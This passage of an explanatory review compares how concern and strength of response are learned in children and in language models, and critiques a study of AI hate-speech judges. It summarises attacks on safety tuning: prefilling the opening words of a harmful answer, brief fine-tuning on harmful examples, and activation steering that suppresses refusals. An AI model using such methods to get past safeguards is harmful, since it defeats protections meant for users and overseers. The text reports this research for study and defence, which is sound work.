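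Another explanation is that safety tuning changes too little of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared tuned models with the untuned models they came from. They gave both models harmful requests along with harmful answers, and measured how much the models' predictions differed at each token of the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

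D = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)],

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the tuned and untuned models give to each possible next token w. If the two models make identical predictions, D is zero. For both the Llama and Gemma models they tested, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the tuned model's predictions were much closer to those of the model that had had no safety training.

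They then tried the reverse, making untuned models begin their replies with a refusal. The untuned Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". For an untuned Gemma model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In written text, people who apologise and say they can't help rarely go on to help, so a model that has learned to predict text will usually continue the refusal.

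This explains why some attacks work. If an attacker writes the first few words of a harmful answer for a tuned model, the model often continues it. The attack's success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more words. Further training can undo the tuning almost as easily. After six small updates on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful replies from a tuned Llama model rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions again changed most at the start of the reply.

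Qi and colleagues blame a gap in the training data. People who write example replies don't normally begin with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one. The researchers wrote examples that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal, and training on them often made models more resistant to common attacks.

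These were small models, and the work is more than two years old. Later researchers have made the effects of tuning last further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged and standard preference tuning on three models, measuring how much each lowered the probability of the words in unsafe replies. The total reduction was about three times larger with staged training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary tuning has usually faded, the average reduction rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also better resisted attacks that supply the opening words of a reply.

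Both remedies left pretraining unchanged. Developers made the models sturdier by changing the post-training examples or their order, long after the models had learned what harm is. This is probably the best evidence that separate learning isn't the main cause of this particular weakness. It doesn't show that separate learning is harmless, since neither study included a model that had learned concern and response together from the start.

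If narrow tuning is the cause, safety should fail where the tuning data was sparse, whatever the moral subject. A model that has had equally little practice at recovering in fraud and poison cases should be equally easy to push past its refusals in both. Its safety should also improve steadily as developers add examples from more settings. If the joint-learning argument is right, this improvement will level off below what joint training achieves.

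### The character a model is playing

During pretraining, a model learns to predict what many different people and fictional characters would say. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users are mostly dealing with that character. So each training example affects more than one kind of reply, because it is also evidence about who the Assistant is. In probability terms,

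P(character | request, reply) ∝ P(reply | request, character) × P(character).

A reply that a malicious person would be more likely to give than a decent one raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious.

This would explain why a model trained to write insecure computer code in reply to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing the same code was then consistent with a cooperative character who did as the user asked. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. *Story Imprinting* (2026) complicates it by showing that the Assistant picked up traits from characters it resembled even when the model was trained only on third-person stories about people, which contained no Assistant replies from which to infer its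 character.

The persona account also challenges the claim that models learn concern and strength of response separately. Characters in books and conversations have both. A nurse in a novel notices that a patient is in pain and hurries, while a bored clerk notices and does nothing. To predict what each will do, a model has to learn how that character's reactions depend on what the character has noticed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona partly in this way, as consistent values that predict behaviour when combined with a situation. Post-training might then select a character whose concern and strength of response already fit together.

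*Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers some support. Probes detected emotional content as well in models that had only been pretrained as in tuned ones, and tuning rearranged the representations without creating them. But representing someone's fear is different from responding to it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also warns that the Assistant may be a patchwork of fragments from many speakers. It could then combine one speaker's fine moral judgement with another's indifference, producing the weak link that defenders of joint learning expect.

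*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) connects a model's character directly to its refusals. In two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Zhong and Li found one direction in the activations for a compliant persona and another for refusal. Adding the compliant direction to Llama's activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. The replies were not always useful, however, and more than half were incoherent or leaked only partial information.

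Zhong and Li then tried to restore the refusals. Strengthening the refusal direction at an early layer barely helped, but strengthening it at two later layers raised refusals to 65.5%. Removing the compliant direction at layer 20 brought them back to 96.8%. They conclude that the network still computed a refusal, but the persona blocked its expression.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zhong and Li had added the compliant direction at layer 20, and removing it there mostly undid that change. The result at layer 22 is more informative, because the added persona had by then passed through two more layers. Removing the compliant direction there restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. The pattern in Qwen was similar but weaker. The experiment is good evidence that a persona can suppress refusal in small models, but weaker evidence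 about exactly where in the model this happens.

If persona is the main cause of brittleness, many of a model's values should fail together. A user who talks a model into playing a ruthless adviser should find it less honest, less careful about privacy and less worried about violence in the same conversation. If concern and strength are badly joined, the failures should be patchier, and the same model might be firm about violence but careless about fraud, depending on which link was weak. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) makes this easier to test by mapping where the Assistant sits among a model's other possible characters, so researchers can check whether odd behaviour comes from drifting away from it.

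Lazar doubts that these characters stay coherent on subjects far from the data that shaped them. His group asked models to choose between two statements, made one statement gradually more attractive, and checked whether the models chose it more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, and were more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training. Lazar suspects that on other subjects they fall back towards the jumble of characters in the untuned model, but his group has not yet tested this.

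### Where the three views part

The three views are that joint learning matters, that separate learning is harmless, and that brittleness has another cause. They disagree on these points:

1. **Whether models really learn the two parts separately.** The joint-learning argument needs pretraining to leave much of the strength of response for later. Under the persona account, pretraining teaches whole characters, who already react to what they notice.

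2. **What should set the strength of a response.** For Hoffman and Blair it is an emotional reaction acquired through experience with victims. Bloom and Millière prefer reasoning about what is at stake, and Bloom thinks the emotional route gives too much weight to vivid individuals.

3. **What is missing when a model recognises a harm and helps anyway.** It could be a link between recognition and response, deliberation about conflicting norms, practice at recovering after a bad start, or a stable character. These call for different remedies, so researchers can learn something from which remedy works.

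4. **Whether better moral judgement improves conduct by itself.** Lazar is betting that it will help. Defenders of joint learning expect the gap between judgement and conduct to remain until someone trains the two together.

5. **Whether better post-training is enough.** If more varied examples, deeper safety tuning or a steadier persona can make separately trained models as robust as jointly trained ones, the order of learning matters little.

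6. **Whether separable parts make a model safer.** An engineer can inspect and repair them one at a time, but an attacker who can edit the network may be able to remove the refusal and keep the knowledge.

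## Whether concern and emotional response develop together in people

If children learn what matters and how strongly to react as a single skill, a child who lacks the emotional reaction should also grow up with a poor understanding of right and wrong. Removing a child's emotions to test this would be unethical, so psychologists compare children of different ages, and neurologists compare people who injured a part of the brain early in life with people who injured the same part later. Researchers also study people with psychopathy, who respond weakly to other people's suffering, often from childhood.

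### Ordinary childhood

Children respond to distress before they can say much about why hurting people is wrong. Decety, Michalska and Kinzler (2011) note in *The Contribution of Emotion and Cognition to Moral Sensitivity* that infants begin to comfort people in distress by about 12 months, and that three-year-olds avoid helping someone who has harmed or meant to harm another person.

Their own experiment included 126 people aged 4 to 37, of whom 102 completed brain scans. In the scanner, participants watched clips of about two seconds in which someone hurt a person or broke an object, either on purpose or by accident. The clips hid people's faces so that participants couldn't catch an emotion from a victim's expression. Afterwards, participants watched the clips again and rated how sad and upset they felt, how mean the person was, how wrong the act was and how much they would punish it.

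Participants of all ages rated deliberate harm as more wrong than accidental harm, and hurting a person as more wrong than damaging an object. But older participants showed a bigger gap between the punishment they gave for deliberately hurting someone and for deliberately breaking something. According to the University of Chicago's *Changes in brain circuitry play role in moral sensitivity*, young children also tended to see everyone who did damage as malicious, even when it was an accident. Children therefore already notice what matters by about age four, but the strength of their response takes much longer to become proportionate.

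The scans showed a similar shift. In young children, the amygdala responded much more strongly to deliberate than to accidental harm to a person. This difference shrank with age (r = −0.39), mostly during childhood and early adolescence. In the vmPFC, the difference grew with age (r = 0.25), and activity in the two regions was more closely linked in adults than in children aged four to seven. Age accounts for about 15% of the variation in the amygdala difference, a moderate relationship, and 6% in the vmPFC difference, a small one.

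Adults reported being less upset than children when an object broke but about as upset when a person got hurt, so their weaker amygdala response doesn't mean that they cared less. It does suggest that wrongness ratings don't depend directly on the size of the amygdala response. If they did, adults should have rated deliberate harm as less wrong than children did, although people of different ages may use a rating scale differently.

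Decety and colleagues conclude that negative emotion alerts people to the moral importance of a situation and can come before a judgement. Their results are compatible with this, but even the youngest participants had both the emotion and the judgement, so the experiment can't show which came first. The researchers also tested each person only once, and the youngest group had just 21 children. *Developmental frontal lobe imaging in moral judgment* found no change in activity with age at the frontal pole, the part of the brain furthest forward, so activity doesn't increase with age throughout the front of the brain.

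Rottman and Young (2011) describe how preschoolers can form a moral concept of an unfamiliar action by learning that it makes someone cry. Children also learn from the telling-off that follows. Hoffman's theory predicts that children will learn well from victims' tears, but a child could treat the tears as information without becoming upset.

Du, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested the role of empathy more directly in *The relationship between theory of mind and moral sensitivity*, a study of 130 four- and five-year-olds at a Chinese kindergarten. The children heard stories about the cartoon character Peppa Pig, including one in which her dog runs away for good. They scored one point for naming Peppa's feeling and another for saying they felt it too. They also heard 28 descriptions of misbehaviour, such as punching a classmate or using someone else's toothbrush, and said whether each was wrong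 and, if so, how wrong.

More empathic children scored higher on moral sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.32 after the researchers controlled for verbal IQ, gender and age. The researchers also measured *theory of mind*, the ability to understand that other people can have different beliefs from one's own. A child with this ability knows that Peppa will look for her toy plane on the bed, where she left it, even though her mother has moved it to the cupboard. Children with better theory of mind also scored higher on moral sensitivity. In the researchers' analysis, empathy explained part of that link at age four and all of it at age five.

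The link through empathy was small, even at five, when empathy was said to explain all of the link between theory of mind and moral sensitivity. At that age, a rise of one standard deviation in theory of mind went with a rise of only 0.07 standard deviations in moral sensitivity through empathy. At four, the figure was 0.03. The total link was also weaker at five (0.13) than at four (0.23), so empathy had less to explain. Since the children took all the tests at the same stage, the order in which these abilities developed is unknown.

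A more basic problem is that the moral sensitivity score combines noticing a wrong with rating its severity. A child who called every act somewhat inappropriate would score the same as one who saw something wrong with only a third of them but called those very inappropriate. The reported figures also contain an error, because the average scores on four of the questionnaire's five parts are above the paper's stated maximum of 3.

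Naming Peppa's feeling correlated more strongly with moral sensitivity than sharing it did, on every part of the questionnaire. On the fairness part, the correlations were 0.31 for naming and 0.03 for sharing. Some of the apparent effect of feeling may therefore come from understanding other people.

In *happy victimiser* experiments, young children seem to have the concern without the matching emotion. A researcher tells them a story, such as one about a child who steals another child's sweets, and asks whether this was wrong and how the thief feels. Four-year-olds usually say stealing is wrong, but many expect the thief to be happy because the thief now has the sweets. By about eight, most children expect the thief to feel bad. Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian described this pattern in 1988.

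Children who would feel awful about stealing may reasonably suppose that thieves enjoy it, so asking them how a thief feels doesn't show whether they learn the rule before the guilt. Tina Malti and Tobias Krettenauer later pooled studies that compared children's answers with their behaviour. Children who expected wrongdoers to feel bad tended to be somewhat kinder and less aggressive. The link with aggression was stronger when researchers asked children how they would feel in the wrongdoer's place, which suggests that this is the better question.

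### Injuries in adulthood

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) can leave an adult unable to live sensibly, though still able to discuss right and wrong. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* reports that patients typically do normally on tests of language, memory and general intelligence, but in daily life they are self-centred, lack empathy, make poor decisions and behave inappropriately. Their emotions are blunted, apart from occasional outbursts.

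The best-documented patient, E.V.R., was a successful professional before developing a tumour in this region, according to *Impaired social response reversal* (2000). In 1991, the neurologists Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio published a study of E.V.R.'s moral reasoning. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's standard interview, which includes a story about a poor man who steals a drug to save his dying wife. The interviewer scores a person's reasons, whichever verdict they give. There are three levels of reasoning. People at the first level mostly reason about avoiding punishment, those at the second appeal to other people's expectations and the law, and those at the third appeal to general principles.

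*Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 27 studies, including the study of E.V.R., who was injured at 35. Five years after the injury, E.V.R.'s moral reasoning was on the border between the second and third levels, which is normal for an adult.

In one card game, some packs pay well but lose money overall. Healthy players learn to avoid these packs and begin to sweat slightly before drawing from one, which researchers detect as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Patients with vmPFC damage keep choosing the bad packs and don't develop this warning response. Damasio's theory of bodily warnings draws heavily on this result.

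Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012), in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, report a similar pattern for moral dilemmas. Healthy people with stronger skin responses are less willing to endorse harming one person for the greater good. Patients with vmPFC damage endorse such harm more often and lack the usual skin response beforehand. This finding comes from an experiment with only eight patients.

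Other head injuries can also reduce emotional empathy without an obvious loss of intellect. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (Williams, Wood and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparison in which about 61% of 89 people with traumatic brain injuries had low emotional empathy, against 31% of a healthy group. The injured people's empathy had no significant relationship with their verbal ability or mental flexibility.

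So an adult who learned concern and emotional response in the ordinary way can later have one without the other, but the separation isn't complete. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* disputes the view that social knowledge survives ventromedial damage intact. The study compared 20 patients with that damage, nine with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex and 23 healthy people.

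Brain injuries in adulthood can alter moral judgements too. *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010) reports on nine patients injured between the ages of 33 and 59. They judged attempted harm more leniently than other people did, and accidental harm more harshly. Suppose someone stirs what they believe is poison into a colleague's coffee, but it turns out to be sugar. There is no victim to feel sorry for, so an onlooker has to react to the intention alone. A patient may understand the intention but still give it too little weight. That would be a fault in how strongly the patient responds, but it would affect their moral judgements as well as their conduct.

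### Injuries in childhood

In 1999 a team in Iowa that included Damasio reported on two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged when they were babies. A vehicle ran over one of them when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but by three she barely responded to scolding or punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family, lied constantly and attacked people. Later, she was dangerously insensitive to her own baby's needs. The other had surgery for a brain tumour at three months and had only mild difficulties in his first years at school. By 23 he had large debts, couldn't keep a job and sometimes assaulted people. Neither showed guilt. Both grew up in stable, middle-class homes, and their siblings behaved normally.

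Unlike E.V.R., these two reasoned badly about moral questions. They treated Kohlberg's dilemmas mostly as problems of avoiding punishment, as a child might. They also often failed to identify the main issue in a social dilemma, so they had trouble detecting what matters as well as reacting to it. In other ways they resembled patients injured as adults. They scored normally on most measures of intelligence, chose badly in the card game and showed no warning response before a bad choice, although they sweated normally at a sudden loud noise.

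The Iowa team had also studied more than 25 people whose injury to the same brain region happened in adulthood. These patients generally didn't steal or attack anyone, and when they made bad decisions, they were usually the ones who suffered.

Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues followed this up with a larger group. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) describes how they gave 50 imaginary situations to people whose vmPFC was damaged at 16 or younger. Some situations offered an easy selfish gain, such as lying on a CV or harming an annoying boss. People with these early injuries accepted the selfish acts more often than healthy people, people whose vmPFC was damaged in adulthood, and people with early damage elsewhere in the brain. The last comparison makes it less likely that childhood brain injuries in general have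 this effect.

Within the group, people injured before age five accepted selfish acts most often, followed by those injured between 8 and 17. People injured between 30 and 60 rarely accepted them, much like healthy people.

Even so, the early injuries hadn't destroyed moral judgement in general. When a situation called for breaking a rule to protect other people, such as lying to save them from physical harm, people with early injuries answered much as everyone else did. Taber-Thomas and colleagues concluded that they do appreciate other people's welfare, but have trouble giving it enough weight against their own interests.

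### Why the timing of an injury is informative

Empathy and moral sensitivity could be correlated in healthy children for many reasons. Children might learn what matters through empathy, or patient parents might encourage both. Comparing early and late brain injuries gives better evidence for joint development, because the damage affects roughly the same region but the time available for learning before the injury differs.

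If emotion only helped people act on what they already knew, early and late injuries should leave moral knowledge equally intact. An adult who loses the emotional response can still draw on decades of earlier learning, which a person injured at three months never had. The results favour the view that children also need emotion to learn the rules, but they come from very few people. The main studies are below, with ages and numbers from Lloyd and colleagues.

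| Age at injury | People injured | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days and 4 years | 2 | Kohlberg's interview | Mostly reasoned about punishment |
| 3 months and 15 months | 2 | Kohlberg's interview | Reasoned about punishment |
| 7 years | 1 | Kohlberg's interview | First or second level |
| 13 years or younger | 16 | Shorter interview | Less mature reasoning than 12 healthy children |
| 2 to 13 years | 15 | Picture scenarios | Less mature reasoning than 15 healthy children |
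| Birth to 16 years | 8 | Written dilemmas | Accepted more selfish acts |
| 35 years | 1 | Kohlberg's interview | Normal adult reasoning |
| 26 to 51 years | 6 | Kohlberg's interview | Second or third level |
| 33 to 59 years | 6 | Written dilemmas | Accepted more harm in hard cases, but few selfish acts |

Lloyd and colleagues conclude that earlier injuries impair moral thinking more. That is probably right, but much of the apparent trend in childhood comes from five patients, and the review is inconsistent about two of them. In the text, both people in the first row are at the lowest level of reasoning, but in the summary table one of them is higher. The person injured at seven is at the second level in the text and the first in the table. With so few patients, a change in either score would noticeably alter the trend.

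The 15 children in the table, aged 8 to 16 when tested, come from *Moral reasoning in children with focal brain insults to frontotemporal regions*. Their injuries included damage to the temporal as well as the frontal lobes, so this larger group provides weaker evidence about the vmPFC in particular. In this group too, earlier injuries were associated with less mature reasoning.

Some patients also entered the literature because they behaved badly. Psychiatrists noticed the two in the first row because of their severely abnormal behaviour, and a person with a similar injury and an uneventful life might never have met a researcher. A later Iowa series shows some of the variation among seven people who had damage to various parts of the prefrontal cortex, acquired before birth or by about age five. Five had poor social function despite roughly normal intelligence, a sixth had both poor social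 function and wider cognitive problems, and the seventh had no significant impairment.

Researchers also often asked the two groups different questions. Lloyd and colleagues found that studies of age at injury usually scored people's reasons, while studies of particular brain regions usually recorded which action people chose. They describe comparisons between these studies as almost impossible. The two Iowa comparisons deserve the most weight because they gave the same test to people with early and late injuries. However, one included two people with early injuries and the other included eight. All were from the same part of the United States, and some may have taken part in both studies.

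The 2014 test's results are harder to interpret because it asked people whether they *would* do something, and someone can admit that they would lie on a CV while knowing that it is wrong. Kohlberg's interview is better evidence about moral understanding because it asks for reasons. But its scores also depend on how well people explain themselves, and a child whose behaviour drives friends away gets less practice at that. Lloyd and colleagues note that adolescents with brain injuries differed less from healthy adolescents in their decisions than in their reasons.

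The vmPFC also does more than produce moral emotions. Both patients in the 1999 report did badly on puzzles that required them to learn from repeated mistakes. Perhaps early damage makes it harder for a child to learn from any kind of consequence, and so harder to learn moral rules. If so, children would still need feedback to acquire moral knowledge, but the two cases would be weaker support for Hoffman and Blair, who give a special role to the victim's distress.

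*The neurobiology of moral sense* misstates the age limit, associating severe antisocial behaviour with damage before 16 *years* of age, whereas the 1999 patients were injured before 16 *months*. This changes how long children might remain vulnerable. Studies of people injured in their teens have had mixed results. In one, adolescents with mostly mild injuries reasoned as well as their peers. In another, only those with more serious injuries reasoned at the lowest level. A third found less mature reasoning regardless of severity.

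### Psychopathy

Psychopathy looks like the reverse of early brain injury, since the feeling is weak but the knowledge seems to survive. *Cultivating conscience* (Tuck and Glenn, 2021) discusses young people with conduct disorder, a lasting pattern of violating other people's rights or major social rules. Some also have *callous-unemotional traits*, such as a lack of guilt and of concern for others. These young people can work out what someone else is thinking or feeling but are not moved by it. Their amygdala and vmPFC respond less than usual to signs of distress.

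Tuck and Glenn argue that adults with psychopathy can reason very well about hypothetical moral situations but lack the feeling of what is moral. Other researchers have mostly not found a large gap in moral knowledge between people with psychopathy and others. Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) gave moral dilemmas to a small group of psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. All three groups gave similar verdicts.

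People who want to impress a psychologist have a reason to give the approved answer. To try to avoid this problem, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) asked prisoners to sort acts into moral wrongs and breaches of convention, and told them how many acts belonged in each group. This meant that prisoners couldn't look good by calling everything a serious moral wrong. Those with higher overall psychopathy scores were no worse at the task, although some narrower traits predicted performance.

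Marshall and colleagues (2018) pooled the research and found that psychopathy was only weakly related to unusual moral judgement. If children could acquire moral knowledge only through strong emotional reactions to victims, the relationship should be much stronger. Children seem to have other ways to learn the rules, such as listening to what people say about them.

Someone who thinks concern and emotional response develop together can reply that these tests are too easy. A prisoner could sort the acts correctly just by knowing what most people think, as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids. A harder test would require people to spot a moral problem that nobody has pointed out, as the witnesses to a colleague's humiliation have to do. Readers of written dilemmas are usually told who will be hurt, so they have much less to notice for themselves.

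Tuck and Glenn distinguish a largely inherited form of psychopathy from one that develops as an emotional adaptation to abuse or rejection. A person with the second form may have reacted normally to other people's distress for several years before it developed. Studies that combine the two forms can't show how much someone learns about morality when their emotional response to others' distress is weak from the start.

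### Whether more feeling changes the verdict

Brain injury and psychopathy show what happens when people feel too little. Researchers have also tried making people feel more, usually by exposing them to something disgusting, for instance a bad smell, before they judge something unrelated. Tuck and Glenn cite such studies to support their view that moral judgement depends on gut reactions.

But when the psychologists Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the fifty disgust experiments, they found only a very small average effect. If people's ratings of a theft typically varied by 20 points on a 100-point scale, disgust would make the average rating about two points harsher.

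This counts against the view that a passing feeling can easily change an adult's moral judgement, but much less against Hoffman's and Blair's accounts, because a bad smell in a laboratory is unrelated to a victim's distress. An adult's judgement could be fairly insensitive to stray emotions even if emotion was essential while the adult was learning.

### A sensitive period or a head start

Feeling and moral understanding go together to some extent in ordinary children, but brain injury in adults and psychopathy show that either can be impaired much more than the other. This rules out a strong version of joint development, in which they form a single ability. A weaker version is still plausible, in which emotional reactions help children learn what matters and how much, and adults can keep that knowledge if the reactions fade.

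The results on psychopathy and early prefrontal injury are the hardest to reconcile. Both conditions involve weak emotional responses from an early age, yet people with psychopathy do well on tests of moral knowledge and some people with early injuries do badly. Psychopathy may reduce emotional learning without abolishing it. Early prefrontal damage may disrupt learning from all kinds of consequences. Both explanations could be true, and researchers haven't given the two groups the same full set of tests.

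Neurologists sometimes interpret the effect of age as evidence for a *sensitive period*, a stage of childhood when emotional experience shapes moral understanding more easily than it does later. The injury studies are consistent with this, but it may simply be that someone injured at 12 has more knowledge to rely on, having had 11 more years of moral learning than someone injured at one. Earlier injuries would then do more damage even if people learned equally well at every age.

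To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study people who began to respond emotionally only later in life. Treatment might eventually make this possible. Tuck and Glenn want to use drugs and other technologies to produce moral feelings in adolescents and young adults who lack them, in some cases under compulsion, which raises ethical problems. If such a treatment worked at 16 and the person then learned restraint as readily as a small child does, there would be little reason to believe in a sensitive period. The case for one would be much stronger if years of ordinary experience did little to connect the new feelings to conduct.

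## Whether AI judges separate what human raters join

Chun bases the claim that language models separate concern from strength of response on a comparison of human raters with 40 judge models, presented in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, a poster for a 2026 workshop in Seoul. Developers use judges' scores to rank models and train new ones, so a judge's mistakes can spread. Chun reports that the two are tightly coupled in people but "more separable" in judge models. However, the difference may come mostly from how the study measured them.

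### The comments and the judges

The comments come from a public collection called Measuring Hate Speech. For this collection, 11,143 online workers in the United States rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*). The workers answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanised a group or called for violence. A statistical model combined the answers into one score, running from supportive to genocidal.

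Chun used 3,032 of these comments and 50 target groups. Each judge received a comment, the name of the group and a rubric, and was told to apply its own moral judgement. It replied with a score from −5 (strongly harmful to the group) to +5 (strongly supportive). Chun analysed the scores at the sentence level, which gave 522,292 observations.

The human raters and AI judges answered different questions. A person who agrees that a comment is insulting is describing it, while a judge that gives it −4 is rating how bad it is. This could explain some of the difference between their answers.

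### How the two scores work

Chun places each comment on six moral axes from moral foundations theory, which is associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. For each target group, Chun estimates how strongly each axis predicts the severity of the human ratings, which gives a list of six weights, R. The same procedure applied to an AI judge's scores gives a second list, C. If R has a large weight on care and a small one on purity, people's ratings of comments about that group depended much more on care than on purity.

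The orientation score treats the two lists as arrows in a six-dimensional space and compares their directions:

orientation = (1 + cos θ)/2, where cos θ = R·C / (|R||C|).

Here θ is the angle between the arrows. The score is 1 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths make no difference. The calibration error compares the weights axis by axis and takes the root mean square difference:

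error = √[Σ(Cₖ − Rₖ)² / 6].

Suppose the human weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0), so people respond to care and, half as strongly, to equality. Judge A doubles every weight, giving (1.2, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0). Judge B responds only to proportionality, and only slightly, giving (0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0). Their calibration errors are almost the same, at 0.274 for A and 0.277 for B, but their orientation scores are 1 and 0.5.

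Halving A's weights removes its error completely, but B needs a different repair because rescaling its weights doesn't make it respond to care. Shrinking B's weights lowers its error to 0.274 at best, and at that point B gives every comment the same score.

Chun crosses the two measures to get four types of judge:

| | Low orientation | High orientation |
|---|---|---|
| **High calibration error** | Misaligned: wrong concerns, wrong strength | Calibration gap: right concerns, wrong strength |
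| **Low calibration error** | Orientation gap: wrong concerns, but little error | Aligned: right concerns, right strength |

Chun thinks an orientation gap is the hardest failure to catch, because the judge looks accurate on summary measures. To fix it, Chun suggests giving the judge evidence about the particular target group or fine-tuning it on that group, rather than adding more preference tuning. For a calibration gap, Chun suggests rescaling the scores afterwards. Chun also proposes sending each group's comments to whichever judge handles them best, instead of relying on one larger model. Chun reports no trial of these remedies in the poster.

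### The main results

Judges came closest to the human scores when their orientation was high and their calibration error was low. The arithmetic nearly guarantees this. If the axes are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the average squared gap between the scores predicted by the two sets of weights is six times the squared calibration error. The result is a useful check that the measures work, but it offers little evidence about how people or models make moral judgements.

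Chun plotted the orientation score and calibration error of each person and each AI judge for each target group, then fitted one straight line to the people's points and another to the AI judges' points.

| | Slope | R² | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1.32 | 0.56 | 241 |
| Models | −0.27 | 0.76 | 2,097 |

When orientation rises by 0.1, the error falls by about 0.13 in people but only 0.03 in models. Chun infers that when people respond to the right concerns, the right strength follows, whereas in judges the two "move more independently". (The number of points for models must be a mistake, since 40 judges and 50 groups make at most 2,000 pairings. Elsewhere the poster gives 1,997.)

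The R² figures, however, suggest that the two scores are less independent, in the ordinary sense, in models than in people. R² is the share of the variation in error that the line accounts for, and it is higher for models. It implies a correlation between orientation and error of about −0.87 in models and −0.75 in people, so the orientation score alone predicts the error better for a model than for a person.

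The models' line is shallower because of how widely the scores are spread. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of calibration errors to the spread of orientation scores. Calculated from the published figures, this ratio is about 1.8 in people and 0.3 in models. Chun's contrast therefore depends on why people's calibration errors vary so much, and there are reasons for this unrelated to socialisation.

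### What the calibration error contains

Chun describes direction and magnitude as the two independent components of any comparison between vectors. That is reasonable, but the calibration error doesn't isolate magnitude. If a and b are the lengths of R and C, and M is the orientation score,

error² = [(a − b)² + 4ab(1 − M)] / 6.

Only the first term, (a − b)², is purely a difference in strength. The second appears whenever the directions differ, even if the strengths match exactly. When both vectors have length L, the formula becomes

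error = 2L√(1 − M) / √6.

So the error falls as orientation improves even among raters who all respond with the same overall strength, which means a downward slope is not evidence that strength follows concern. Doubling L also doubles the slope, so a steep slope may just mean the vectors are long.

Length depends on the units. Judges used a scale from −5 to +5, but UC Berkeley's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* classes a comment as hate speech when its combined human score is above about 0.5, and as neutral or ambiguous when the score is between −1 and 0.5. Researchers usually standardise such scores by dividing each set by its own standard deviation. Chun's poster doesn't mention this step, and without it, slopes of −1.32 and −0.27 may be in different units.

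### Too few ratings from each person

Standardising would still leave a shortage of data on each human rater. Kennedy and colleagues gave each worker 26 comments, and the public release has about 17 ratings per worker, spread across a range of target groups. That is very little data for estimating six weights for one person's response to one group. By comparison, a judge's weights for a group are estimated from about 260 sentence-level observations.

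The human data may be even sparser in a sample the size of Chun's. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) drew 3,000 comments from the same collection, leaving out 70 that many workers had rated, and found only 7,082 human votes on them. The public release has 7,912 workers, so that averages less than one vote per worker. Chun may have relied on the 70 heavily rated comments or combined workers in some way, but doesn't explain in the poster how the 241 human points were obtained.

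So little data can produce a steep line by itself. Suppose two people respond identically, and their responses exactly match the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0). Because each rated only a few comments, the estimate for one is off by 0.2 on the third axis, and the other is off by 1. The first person gets an orientation score of 0.98 and an error of 0.08, and the second gets 0.78 and 0.41. A line through these two points has a slope of about −1.6, which is steeper than the human line in Chun's study.

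Researchers could check for this with little extra work by re-estimating each judge's weights from only as many comments as a person rated. If the judges' line became much steeper, the original contrast would mostly reflect the difference in the amount of data. If it stayed shallow, Chun's interpretation would be much more plausible.

The original analysis of the collection also gives some reason to doubt that the strength of people's responses simply follows from their concerns. Kennedy and colleagues estimated how hateful a comment had to be before each worker chose a more severe answer. These estimates had a reliability of 94%, so some workers were consistently harsher than others about similar comments. But the model assumes that everyone is judging the same quality, so it can't show whether harsher workers also noticed different things.

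### Failures hidden by a good average

Thirteen of the 40 judges looked aligned by their median score across target groups, but 12 of those 13 had an orientation gap for at least one group, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5-mini was the only one of the six closed models with no gap. The closed models' gaps were concentrated in political groups.

Finding the orientation gap in 12 of 13 judges is less alarming than it sounds, because each judge had about 50 pairings in which it could appear. If each pairing independently had a 5% chance of falling into the gap, a judge would have a 92% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), which matches the share Chun found. The gap was rare among closed models. The chart marks seven such pairings, while the six closed models that looked aligned had about 300 pairings in total.

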